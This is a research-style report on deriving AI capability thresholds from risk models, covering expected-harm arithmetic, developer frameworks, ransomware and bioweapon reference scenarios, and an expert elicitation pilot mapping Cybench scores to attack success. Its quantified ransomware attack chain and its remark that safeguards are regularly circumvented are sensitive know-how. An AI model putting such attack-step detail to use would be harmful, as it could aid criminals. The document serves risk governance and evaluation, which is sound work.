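# Using expert judgement to set AI capability thresholds and divide a risk budget among threat scenarios

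## Capability, risk and the limits set on each

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, test each new one for abilities that could help someone do great damage, such as finding security flaws in software or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which the company must add stronger safeguards or hold the model back. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first thresholds in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. At a summit in South Korea that year, sixteen companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observed that nobody could tell whether the thresholds then in use kept risk to an acceptable level.

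One way to set a capability threshold is to work backwards from harm. Experts estimate how much damage each of several concrete threat scenarios would cause if a model could pass given tests, and put the threshold where the estimated damage would exceed an agreed limit. Following this method requires distinguishing three things that everyday talk about "dangerous AI" conflates.

Suppose a new model, tested without human guidance, breaks into a copy of a hospital's computer network in four runs out of ten. That success rate is a measure of the model's capability, and another laboratory could repeat the measurement. Risk is the harm that may follow in the world. It also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many criminals want to attack hospitals, whether they can get hold of the model, and how quickly hospitals fix their defences. The same model therefore poses a very different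 risk if a company offers it only to vetted security staff than if the company lets anyone download it. The tolerance is the most risk that a society, a regulator or a company is willing to accept, given the model's benefits. It is a choice about values, so it can't be determined by testing.

### Expected harm

To put a number on risk, analysts usually multiply the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. The result is the expected harm:

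E[H] = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Here each p is the probability of an outcome within a year, and each h is the harm it would do, in deaths or dollars. For a crime that people attempt many times a year, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected harm as E[H] = N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm of a success.

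This calculation uses invented figures for the hospital example. Without AI, criminals make 100 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The baseline expected harm is therefore 100 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $10 million a year. With the new model on public sale, attempts rise to 150 and the success rate to 8%, so expected harm becomes 150 × 0.08 × $2 million, or $24 million a year. The difference of $14 million a year is the uplift, the part of the harm that is due to AI help. More attempts alone would have added $5 million and a higher success rate alone $6 million, but together they add $14 million rather than $11 million because the terms multiply.

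Anterola and colleagues multiply such a figure by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's own servers, less than 1 for access limited to vetted users, and possibly more than 1 for open release of the model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model, which anyone could then copy and modify). If vetting users halved the uplift in the hospital example, it would fall from $14 million to $7 million. With a tolerance of $10 million a year for this kind of attack, the model would be acceptable if released only to vetted users but not if released to the public.

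Uplift has to be measured as an absolute amount. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Expected harm can also hide differences that people care about. Ten deaths every year and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of 10,000 deaths have the same expected harm, yet few governments would treat them alike. Regulators who limit fatalities therefore more often set a maximum frequency for each of several accident sizes, with lower frequencies for larger accidents, than a single limit on expected deaths.

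### Two kinds of threshold

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the tolerable likelihood and severity of harm. Older industries have many of them. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A capability threshold is a specified level of what a model can do, and it does not include a probability of harm.

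Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) distinguish two uses for a risk threshold. A company could estimate the risk of each model before release and compare it with the threshold, as most other industries do. Or it could use the threshold earlier, to work out the level of capability at which risk would become too high, and then test its models against that level. They recommend relying mainly on the second approach for now, because model evaluations give fairly definite results, while risk estimates have to cover rare events with almost no record of past incidents. Estimating risk also requires knowledge that is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable.

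A company that sets its capability thresholds by judgement, without estimating risk because it is so hard to estimate, has no common unit for comparing them. Its cyber threshold might allow ten times as much expected harm as its biological one without anyone noticing. Measuring harm in expected deaths or dollars makes the two comparable. A risk limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is ready for release, that whatever risk it carries is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues concede that a firm limit also gives companies a motive to produce low estimates. They suggest using outside assessors and asking different people about different steps of an attack, so that no one person's answer decides the result.

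The second route is still uncertain, because an error in the risk estimate becomes an error in the threshold and affects every model tested against it. Its advantage is that the estimating happens before a particular release is at stake, when outsiders can still examine it. Because of this uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. They would let a company keep a threshold that is too lax according to the estimates if it has good reason to distrust them or if the capability brings large benefits. This is sensible given the state of the evidence, but it also gives a reluctant company plenty of room to avoid tightening its thresholds.

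### How companies word their thresholds

The thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) come closest to being stated in terms of risk. In version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, a model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks when it gives attackers enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale". The critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons uses the same phrase and ties the uplift to "reference scenarios". The framework gives no figure for "severe", so it does not specify how much expected harm is too much. It adds a lower tier for "significant but not severe" harm from these weapons, but a GovAI staff member complained in a review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, that the company never explains how the two differ in practice.

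OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead defines its two thresholds, High and Critical, by what a model can do. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if, among other possibilities, it can find and exploit "zero-day" flaws (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet this description. The finding concerned what Astra can do with the right tools and access. The threshold did not require OpenAI to estimate how many attacks would follow or what they would cost.

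Anterola and colleagues class Google DeepMind's cyber threshold as outcome-based and OpenAI's as capability-based, and conclude that the same model could reach OpenAI's High level but fall short of Google DeepMind's threshold. An outside tester can check a capability-based threshold more easily, though words like "many" and "hardened" still call for judgement, but nobody knows how much harm such a threshold allows. OpenAI has moved some way towards assessing risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet legal duties. In it, OpenAI reports estimating both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model. But the tiers it publishes still describe abilities, and the top cyber tier repeats the wording of its Critical threshold almost exactly.

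Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) lists four "capability or usage" thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks. An earlier version described the danger but put off setting a threshold, and Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026. The threshold for automated research is the most quantitative of the four. One way a model can reach it is if the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Even so, readers could take the February wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified it in April, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

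Anthropic has also loosened the link between thresholds and limits on risk. Its previous policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. In regular risk reports, it explains whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. It decides how much risk to tolerate case by case, without fixing a number beforehand.

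All three companies have a threshold for help with biological or chemical weapons, so the wordings can stand side by side.

| Company | Who receives the help | Harm named | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| OpenAI, tier 2 | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creation of known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
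| Anthropic, known weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None stated |

For novel weapons, Anthropic does give an example of a baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The last column matters because uplift is the difference a model makes over the baseline, so it shrinks as the baseline rises. A model that adds a great deal to what a novice could do in 2021 may add little to what the same novice can do with a rival's model today. Google DeepMind uses the older baseline to decide whether a model has reached a capability level, but when deciding on a release it may also consider what other public models offer. If those models are as capable and have weak safeguards, it considers the added risk of its own release likely to be low. Koessler and colleagues worry about companies also counting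 the systems they expect from competitors, since each company could then behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

These texts will change again. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to suit more capable models.

### What the law defines

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. Under the Act's accompanying General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, OpenAI publishes a summary of its safety and security framework, covering how it assesses and mitigates these risks and protects its models. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to document how they manage catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act also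 requires companies to mitigate them. As Anterola and colleagues summarise the two state laws, a catastrophic risk is a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

This definition supplies only half of a risk threshold, because it sets a severity but no probability. OpenAI's own version, which it wrote with these laws in view, covers "foreseeable and material" risks, and a developer could read that as one chance in ten or one in ten thousand. The definition in SB 53 also concerns a single incident, whereas expected harm adds up all the incidents in a year. If a model made 2,000 small attacks a year each $1 million more costly, it would do $2 billion of damage annually without causing a catastrophe in the legal sense.

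The meaning of "catastrophic risk" also varies. Anthropic reserves the phrase for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and covers the statutory meaning in separate documents. Its threshold for novel weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19. That is several orders of magnitude worse than 50 deaths, so an expert asked about "catastrophe" needs to know which of the two is meant.

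### From scenarios to thresholds

The method begins with reference scenarios, fixed descriptions of who attacks whom, by what means and under what defences. Analysts build a risk model for each scenario by breaking it into quantities and conditional probabilities. A panel of experts then estimates these values for an AI model that achieves a given result on a benchmark or other risk indicator, and a pooling rule combines their answers into one estimate of expected harm. Separately, whoever has the authority to decide how much risk is tolerable sets a risk budget, a total amount of harm per year. Since one AI model can add to the harm in many scenarios, each scenario receives only a share of the budget. The scenario's capability threshold is the test result at which the estimated uplift begins to exceed that share. The hospital scenario's share is $10 million a year, so its threshold is somewhat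 below the capability level that adds $14 million.

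## Reference scenarios and the risk models built on them

Two experts estimating the harm from AI-assisted cybercrime must each imagine the criminals, the victims and the victims' defences, and they will probably imagine different ones. A reference scenario fixes these details so that both experts estimate the same thing. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such scenarios, written for SaferAI, a research organisation. In one, about ten professional criminals with roughly $1 million in funding attack a company of 75 to 250 employees that has sound basic security but little beyond that. They break in through a flaw in a public web application, copy the company's data, encrypt its systems and demand a ransom.

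This description leaves open how often such attacks happen and how often they succeed, so it is not a forecast. Experts estimate both afterwards, and they can disagree about the answers while agreeing on the question. A reference scenario has to represent ordinary attacks, so it is not a worst case, which pairs the most capable attacker with the weakest victim and would make the estimates too high. It also has to be narrower than a whole risk domain, such as cyber or biology, because a domain includes thousands of possible attacks and no single probability of success applies to all of them.

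In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences, a definition they borrow from safety engineering. They argue that scenarios can't support decisions until estimates are attached to them, and that the estimates alone don't give a full picture of the risk.

### Attacker, target and means

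To find their nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues listed possible attackers, targets and means of attack separately and then combined them. For attackers, they used a scale from RAND, an American research institute, that runs from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). For targets, they grouped official lists of critical industries, and for means, they started from a study of real attempts to use AI in attacks. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), gives the number of combinations as 560.

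They kept combinations that were common in the past and dropped unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking a power grid. They also dropped near-duplicates and any scenario in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference.

| Attacker | Target | Means |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, a lone amateur | Small and medium firms, regional banks | Phishing, then altered invoices |
| OC2, one to three people | Data-rich organisations such as clinics and law firms | Bought passwords, data theft, extortion |
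| OC2, one to three people | Small and medium firms | Phishing to steal passwords for resale |
| OC3, about ten professionals | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies | Flooding a service with traffic |
| OC3, about ten professionals | Small and medium firms | Flaw in a web application, ransomware |
| OC3, about ten professionals | Large firms | Flaw in a web application, ransomware |
| OC4, a leading state-level group | Regional electricity utility | Sabotage through the office network |
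| OC4, a leading state-level group | Major electricity utility | Sabotage through the office network |
| OC5, a top state unit | Large weapons and aerospace contractor | Self-rewriting malware, theft of secrets |

The ransomware and sabotage scenarios come in pairs that differ mainly in the size of the victim, so analysts can see whether AI lets the same attackers attack larger targets. All nine scenarios measure harm in dollars, including those where people could die.

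Because the team removed attacks that AI was unlikely to help with, the average uplift across the nine scenarios is probably higher than the average across all cybercrime. The team also favored common attacks over novel ones, such as an AI agent spreading a worm among self-driving cars. In their method paper, Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that novel attacks will be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. By that reasoning, a set chosen in late 2025 was due for review by late 2026.

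### The risk equation

The expected harm of each scenario is the product of four quantities:

E[H] = A × T × P × h

A is the number of attackers and T is the number of attempts each makes in a year. Together they replace N in the earlier formula, while P and h are still the chance of success and the average harm of a success. Splitting N is useful because AI can raise A by drawing in new criminals, or T by letting existing ones work faster. The split makes less sense once AI systems attack without people. Anterola and colleagues point out that the volume of attacks might then depend on what the AI can do rather than on how many criminals there are.

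P is the hardest of the four to judge as a whole, so analysts break it into steps. Murray and colleagues took theirs from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics. They kept a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the whole attack. When every step must succeed, the chance of success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of passing that step for an attacker who has passed all the earlier ones. For the ransomware attack on a smaller firm, nine steps carry a real chance of failure. Without AI, the team put the chance of getting in at 60%, running malicious software at 50%, gaining administrator rights at 70%, mapping the network at 85% and spreading through it at 65%. Gathering the data and keeping contact with the software each got 90%, sending the data out 85%, and encrypting the systems 80%. No step looks especially hard, but the product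 is 6.4%.

The product of the step probabilities can never exceed the smallest of them. If one step stays at 1%, the attacker's overall chance is still only 1% even when an AI model makes every other step certain. Errors also multiply. If an expert's estimate for each of nine steps is 10% too low, the overall estimate is about 61% too low, because 0.9⁹ is about 0.39.

More steps are therefore not always better. A narrow step is easier to picture and to match to a benchmark, but each split may leave out a way of completing the step that an expert would have accounted for when judging it as a whole. Murray and colleagues add in their method paper that experts may imagine different mechanisms for the same narrow step, so their combined answers may not describe an attack that could really happen. Murray and colleagues stop splitting once they think an expert can estimate each step.

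### Steps with more than one route

Some steps have alternatives. A criminal who wants to enter a hospital's network can exploit a software flaw or trick an employee with a phishing email, and can try both. The attacker fails only if every route fails, so for independent routes the chance of passing the step is

p = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where the symbol ∏ means that the terms for all the routes are multiplied together.

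In the invented hospital example, 5% of attempts succeeded without AI and 8% with it. Suppose a flaw gets the attacker in 25% of the time and phishing 20%. The chance of entry is then 1 − 0.75 × 0.80, or 40%. If 12.5% of attackers who get in go on to succeed, 5% of all attempts succeed. Now suppose the new AI model writes much better phishing emails, which raises phishing's success rate to 52%, but doesn't help attackers exploit the flaw. The chance of entry rises to 1 − 0.75 × 0.48, or 64%, and the share of all attempts that succeed rises to 8%.

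An analyst who modelled only the software flaw would get 25% × 12.5%, or about 3.1%, both before and after. At $2 million per success, the analyst would estimate the baseline at $6.25 million a year, when it is really $10 million. The estimate of the uplift would be even further off, because it would include the $3.1 million added by the rise from 100 attempts to 150 but miss the effect of better phishing. The true uplift is $14 million. With a tolerance of $10 million, this analyst would approve a public release that the full model rules out.

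The formula can also overestimate the chance of entry. If one alert security team tends to stop both routes, the routes are not independent, and the chance of entry falls below 40%, to as little as 25% (the better route alone). If the attacker has time for only one route, the chance of entry depends only on the route chosen. Murray and colleagues treat such a choice as a separate kind of step. Textbook versions of the formula also include a "leak" term for routes that nobody listed. A leak of 10% would raise the hospital's baseline chance of entry from 40% to 46%. The method paper acknowledges the term's importance but sets it to zero for simplicity, which lowers the estimates.

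### A baseline without AI

Ransomware was costing companies money long before chatbots could write code, and analysts measure uplift as the harm a model would add to those existing losses. They have to estimate this baseline, so any mistake in it carries over to the uplift. If experts think a model would raise the harm in a scenario by half, the uplift is $50 million a year on a baseline of $100 million, but $150 million on a baseline of $300 million.

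Murray and colleagues give the full calculation behind their baseline for ransomware against smaller firms. They began with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by others in return for a share of the ransom. They assumed that 200 of these were ten-person gangs, that 40% of the gangs targeted smaller firms, and that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data. About 29% of ransomware attacks begin with a software flaw, and applying that share left roughly ten gangs. Their plausible range was one to 40.

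For attempts per gang, they calculated 150 a year from the hours that an attack takes, 350 from past successes and 400 from the income a gang would want. They settled on 200. A successful attack cost the victim about $815,000, made up of $650,000 for recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, on the assumption that 30% of victims pay. With harm rounded to $0.8 million, the baseline is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

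The data behind these figures are poor because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often hide their losses. One source puts the average ransom payment at about $550,000 and another at $3.9 million. One source's count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022 would mean about 160,000 for each criminal, so it presumably included every scan or email. The team counted an attempt only when someone launched an exploit at a vulnerable system.

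Some of the inputs also depend on one another. To get 350 attempts a year from past successes, the team had to assume a success rate of about 10%. The final values imply about 13 successes per gang per year, but the past cases, as the team read them, suggest three or four per person, or about 35 for a gang of ten. Using that figure would make the baseline nearly three times as large.

The team made one check against outside data. Scaled up to all affiliates, its ransom figures imply worldwide payments of about $600 million a year, reasonably close to a published estimate of $813 million. But the check leaves out recovery, which accounts for four-fifths of the harm.

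One outside expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, the researchers inserted false values and rationales for three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and deliberate errors. The team concedes that a reviewer who starts from a finished model may still be biased towards its numbers.

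Baselines like this will become harder to update. The team relied on data from the previous two or three years, before criminals used AI widely, but newer data will already reflect any help AI has given them.

### Why biology has almost no baseline

Anterola and colleagues applied the same approach to biological attacks. They kept the target fixed as a civilian population and varied the attacker from a novice with basic scientific training to a state programme. Their scenario has six stages: ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion. They measured harm in casualties.

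The equation used for cyber attacks also applies to biological attacks, but there are no comparable data to put into it. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that the number of attempts per year is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often attackers complete all the stages, and the casualty figures are hypothetical. Researchers can in principle use later incidents to correct a bad cyber estimate, but the biological estimates remain expert opinion, however carefully it is collected.

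A record without attacks does put an upper limit on the baseline, as Murray and colleagues note in their method paper, but the limit is high. If a type of attack has not happened in 30 years, its true rate could still be as high as one every ten years (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If such an attack would kill a million people, expected deaths could be anywhere from zero to 100,000 a year.

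Experiments can supply part of what is missing. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND study in which some teams planned attacks using a language model and the internet, and others used the internet alone. The two groups' plans showed no statistically significant difference in viability. A trial like this uses a control group to give a baseline for planning, but it doesn't measure how many people would attempt an attack or how many would get through the later stages.

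Anterola and colleagues think that acquisition and delivery can each happen in more than one way, and that a risk model with only one route for each would therefore understate the risk. They add that experts still disagree about how far one route can replace another.

In February 2026, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announced a three-year project for the European Commission's AI Office. The consortium, which includes SaferAI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, will produce more scenarios, along with risk models and thresholds, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

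### When success at one step predicts success at the next

Multiplying the probabilities of passing each step gives the right answer only if each probability describes the attackers who passed all the earlier steps. Suppose that half of all gangs are skilled and pass any step 90% of the time, while the other half pass it 10% of the time. On average, gangs pass each step 50% of the time. Multiplying 50% by itself over five steps gives a success rate of about 3%. The true rate is about 30%, because nearly all the gangs that pass the first step are skilled and will probably pass the rest.

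Murray and colleagues address this by asking experts for the chance of passing each step given success at the one before. This is mathematically sound, since an attacker who has completed one step must have completed all those before it. But it is hard for experts, who have to picture a pool of attackers whose average skill rises as the attack goes on. An expert who pictures the average gang at every step will arrive at the 3% figure.

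Describing the attacker narrowly makes this easier. If the scenario covers only skilled gangs, 90% is the right figure at every step and the problem largely disappears. Anterola and colleagues do this in their biological model, where each probability applies to a single class of attacker. In their cyber model they leave the correlation out. Analysts can also add skill to the risk model as a separate variable that affects several steps at once, but this requires more estimates.

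The method paper also does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although an easier crime should attract more criminals. These new attackers might be less able than existing ones, which would bring the average success rate back down.

### Details left open

Even a careful scenario leaves room for interpretation. The ransomware scenario gives the victim "basic" security, yet the team's range for the attacker's chance of getting in ran from 25% to 90%. That range combines real uncertainty with variation between companies. If one expert pictures a firm that installs updates within a day and another pictures one that takes four months, they may answer 30% and 70% even though they would agree about each firm. The average, 50%, might be right for a mixture of the two kinds of firm, but only if the scenario specifies that mixture.

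Defences also change, but Murray and colleagues hold them fixed while the attackers' AI improves, because they expect criminals to adopt AI faster than companies will. If companies do respond, for instance by using AI to find and repair their own security flaws, the model will overstate the harm. A scenario should therefore state the date or level of defence it assumes, and analysts should revise it when that assumption is out of date.

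Scenarios also need to set limits on time and computing power. Anterola and colleagues discuss tests in which AI models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Raising the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (word fragments) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never completes the attack within 10 million tokens might do so with more. If the scenario doesn't say how much the criminals can spend on computing, experts have to guess.

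It is easy to miss that Murray and colleagues assume every attacker has the model with its safeguards removed and makes full use of it. Real criminals may be refused help, lose their accounts or believe wrong answers. The team suggests multiplying the risk estimate by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but leaves this factor out because people still regularly get round safeguards. The factor would not account for how skilfully attackers use AI. When the team used language models in place of experts, some of the models' answers were based on the assumption that AI tools would hinder elite spies, and the estimated harm from espionage fell below the baseline.

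### Judging whether a few scenarios represent a domain

One check on the scenarios is to compare their harm with the total harm in the domain. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). The $102 million baseline for ransomware against smaller firms is about 0.02% of that. The comparison is rough because the $500 billion includes spending on defence, but the baseline is still only 0.6% of the $16.6 billion in losses that Americans and others reported to the FBI in 2024.

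The scenario covers so little because every detail that makes it easier to estimate also excludes some attacks. The team began with 700 affiliates and ended with ten gangs. To draw conclusions about ransomware in general, an analyst has to scale the result up to the wider class of attacks, which works only if AI helps the rest of the class about as much as it helps the attacks in the scenario.

The paired scenarios cast doubt on this assumption. The two ransomware scenarios have the same kind of gang and means of attack but differ in the size of the victim. With the AI models of late 2025, the estimated harm rose for smaller firms but fell below the baseline for large ones. Language models produced these estimates, and Murray and colleagues think part of the fall came from the way those models expressed their uncertainty. Still, if changing only the size of the victim can turn an increase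 into a decrease, one scenario is weak evidence about similar ones.

Borrowing numbers from a similar scenario has the same weakness. Anterola and colleagues used probabilities from a ransomware scenario to model an attack that aims to take over a whole network, because they had nothing closer. AI helped most with getting in and running software in the ransomware case, but the bottlenecks in the simulated takeover were spreading through the network and getting data out. Varying those two steps within plausible limits moved the chance of success from about 5% to 12%.

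Scenarios can also overlap. Thieves who steal passwords for resale do most of their damage when a ransomware gang buys the passwords, so adding their harm to that of a ransomware scenario may count the same loss twice. Attacks unlike any of the scenarios are even harder to account for. If no one has ever attempted a certain crime, its baseline is zero, and any percentage increase leaves it at zero. Experts then have to estimate the number of attackers without past cases, or whoever sets the risk budget has to reserve part of it for scenarios that nobody modelled.

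## How a panel links a benchmark result to a step in a scenario

In the ransomware scenario, criminals who attack a smaller firm without AI get into its network 60% of the time. To calculate uplift, analysts also need the success rate of criminals who have a given AI model, but they can't count break-ins with a model that hasn't been released. Before release, a developer can test the model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks. Analysts therefore ask experts in both AI and computer crime to estimate the success rate from the benchmark result.

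### The question

In their method paper, Murray and colleagues ask each expert to estimate how likely criminals with full access to a model would be to complete a given step of the attack if a particular task were the hardest the model could solve. The expert answers for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a probability for each level of ability. When a new model appears, analysts can test it, find the hardest task it solves and look up the probability without consulting the experts again. They can also look up probabilities for levels that no model has reached yet, which a company needs to set a capability threshold in advance.

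A model "solves" a task only if it succeeds at it more than nine times out of ten, succeeds at easier tasks too, and usually fails at harder ones. Criminals have no use for the answer to a practice puzzle, but a model that can solve a hard one can presumably do many other things. Murray and colleagues want experts to judge what those things are and which of the victim's defences would still work. For quantities such as the number of gangs or attacks, experts are asked the same question and consider whether AI would let existing criminals attack more often and whether it would draw in less skilled ones.

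All this requires tasks that can be clearly ordered from easy to hard. The 40 security puzzles in the Cybench benchmark can be ordered by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. Models rarely solve a puzzle that took humans a long time if they fail the quicker ones. Solving time is only a rough guide to difficulty, though, since a puzzle can take hours if it is tedious or depends on an obscure fact.

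Few benchmarks are suitable. For their December 2025 study, Murray and colleagues reviewed 24 cyber benchmarks and kept only two, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a collection of real software flaws from schemes that pay outsiders to find them. Many of the other benchmarks used multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model for grading.

### The IDEA protocol

Murray and colleagues collect the answers with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a form of structured expert elicitation also used in environmental risk assessment and political science. Each expert first studies the material and makes an individual estimate, with reasons. The experts then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator. After the discussion, each makes a second estimate, which may be the same as the first. Finally, the analysts aggregate the second estimates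 with a pooling rule.

IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts also answer in rounds and see the group's answers in between. Many Delphi studies aim for consensus, and their organisers add rounds until the answers settle. In IDEA, experts use the discussion to check that they understand the question in the same way, share evidence and test arguments. If they still disagree at the end, they submit different numbers. If half the panel thinks a model would give attackers a 30% chance and the other half thinks 70%, a regulator should know about the split, which a negotiated answer of 50% would hide.

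For each question, an expert gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. People asked for a range they are 90% sure of tend to make it too narrow. Letting them choose the limits and then state their own confidence is meant to reduce this error. Suppose two experts both answer 25% to 60% with a best guess of 40%, but one is 90% confident in the range and the other only 70%. The analysts fit a wider curve to the less confident expert's answers, because that expert sees a 30% chance that the truth lies outside the range.

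### The Cybench pilot

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) put the question to experts for a single step of an attack in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In their scenario, a criminal group sends carefully targeted phishing emails to a company in the S&P 500 (an index of large American firms), installs malicious software on its systems, spreads through the network, and steals data or money. The experts estimated only the chance that the group succeeds in creating and deploying the malicious software. They were to assume that the phishing had worked and that the group had full access to the AI model. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated a baseline of 25% for this step.

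The researchers chose five Cybench puzzles that resembled an attacker's work. In the easiest, which the fastest human team solved in 7 minutes, the player examines a malicious script for hidden text. The second (42 minutes) involves exploiting a memory error in a network program. The third (123 minutes) and fourth (244 minutes) involve getting round restrictions on what a Python program will run. In the hardest (330 minutes), the player has to get past a web firewall and take control of the server behind it. Four other Cybench puzzles took people longer still, one of them more than 24 hours, but had less to do with malicious software.

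The team invited twenty people, of whom eleven accepted, nine came and seven answered every question. The team then dropped two of the seven, who had misunderstood what they were estimating. That left answers from seven people for the two easiest puzzles and from five for the other three. The workshop took two hours online, with 15 minutes for each puzzle: seven and a half to read about it and make a first estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. Each expert gave a single probability instead of IDEA's four numbers.

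The organisers split the experts into two groups because some people's views tend to be overlooked in panels of more than five. One group's average second-round estimates were much higher than the other's.

| Fastest human solution | Higher group | Lower group | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
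| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

The best models of the time could reliably solve most puzzles that took people up to about 32 minutes. For attackers with such a model, Murray and colleagues put the chance of success at 30–35%, or 5 to 10 percentage points above the baseline. A straight line between the averages for 7-minute and 42-minute puzzles gives 33% at 32 minutes.

For a model that can solve everything in Cybench, as later models have done, they give a range of 40–65%. But the five individual answers for the hardest puzzle were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%, all outside that range. Nobody on the panel held the average view of 58%. A threshold based on that average would rely on a compromise between two incompatible views of what the test means.

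### Why the two groups diverged

Both groups had the same documents and timetable, and the organisers had placed colleagues from the same organisation in different groups. The groups' averages were about a point apart on the easiest puzzle and 34 points apart on the hardest.

Members of the higher group reasoned that many criminal gangs have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard technical problems would help them a great deal. They also thought the hardest puzzles were close to real attacks. Members of the lower group replied that a puzzle isolates one problem, while writing malicious software involves many connected problems at once, so a model might solve every puzzle and still add little. They also thought few criminals would know how to get the best out of a language model.

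Discussion within each group seems to have widened the gap between them. Members of the higher group answered 40%, 55% and 60% before discussing the fourth puzzle, and 55%, 60% and 60% afterwards. Members of the lower group answered 32% and 35% before, and both answered 33% afterwards. The difference between the group averages grew from 18 points to 25. On the last puzzle, one member of the lower group wrote that the discussion had given them a reason to think less about how hard the task was and more about whether it resembled a real network.

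Each group had moved towards its own consensus, although IDEA is meant to preserve disagreement. The five answers on the harder puzzles are therefore closer to two independent opinions than to five. With different people in each group, the final average might have been quite different, and a panel that met as a single group might have settled on either view or kept both.

Discussion helped in at least one case. A member of the lower group first answered 75% for the easiest puzzle, while everyone else answered between 25% and 35%, and changed to 30% after talking to the others. That member may well have misread the question, since the first answer was so far from the rest.

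Murray and colleagues suggest that the lower group's estimates could be the minimum uplift to expect. But two or three people's opinions can't establish a minimum, and the cautious choice when setting a safety threshold is to use the higher estimate of harm.

### The order of the tasks and the wording of the question

The experts worked through the puzzles from easiest to hardest, and some reported afterwards that they had felt drawn to raise their estimate each time. Estimates shouldn't fall as the puzzles get harder, because a model that can solve the fourth puzzle can also solve the first three, so it is at least as useful as a model that stops at the third. But the increases may be too large. An expert who feels that each new puzzle should add ten points may add them even if the puzzle shows little about malicious software. The organisers could have measured this effect by showing the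 puzzles to different experts in different orders.

Two experts in the higher group instead lowered their estimates from the second puzzle to the third. One explained that the third was more tedious than creative, and that a model able to solve the second might be more useful to a criminal. That is a reasonable comparison of the two tasks, but the researchers wanted to know how useful a model would be if it could do both.

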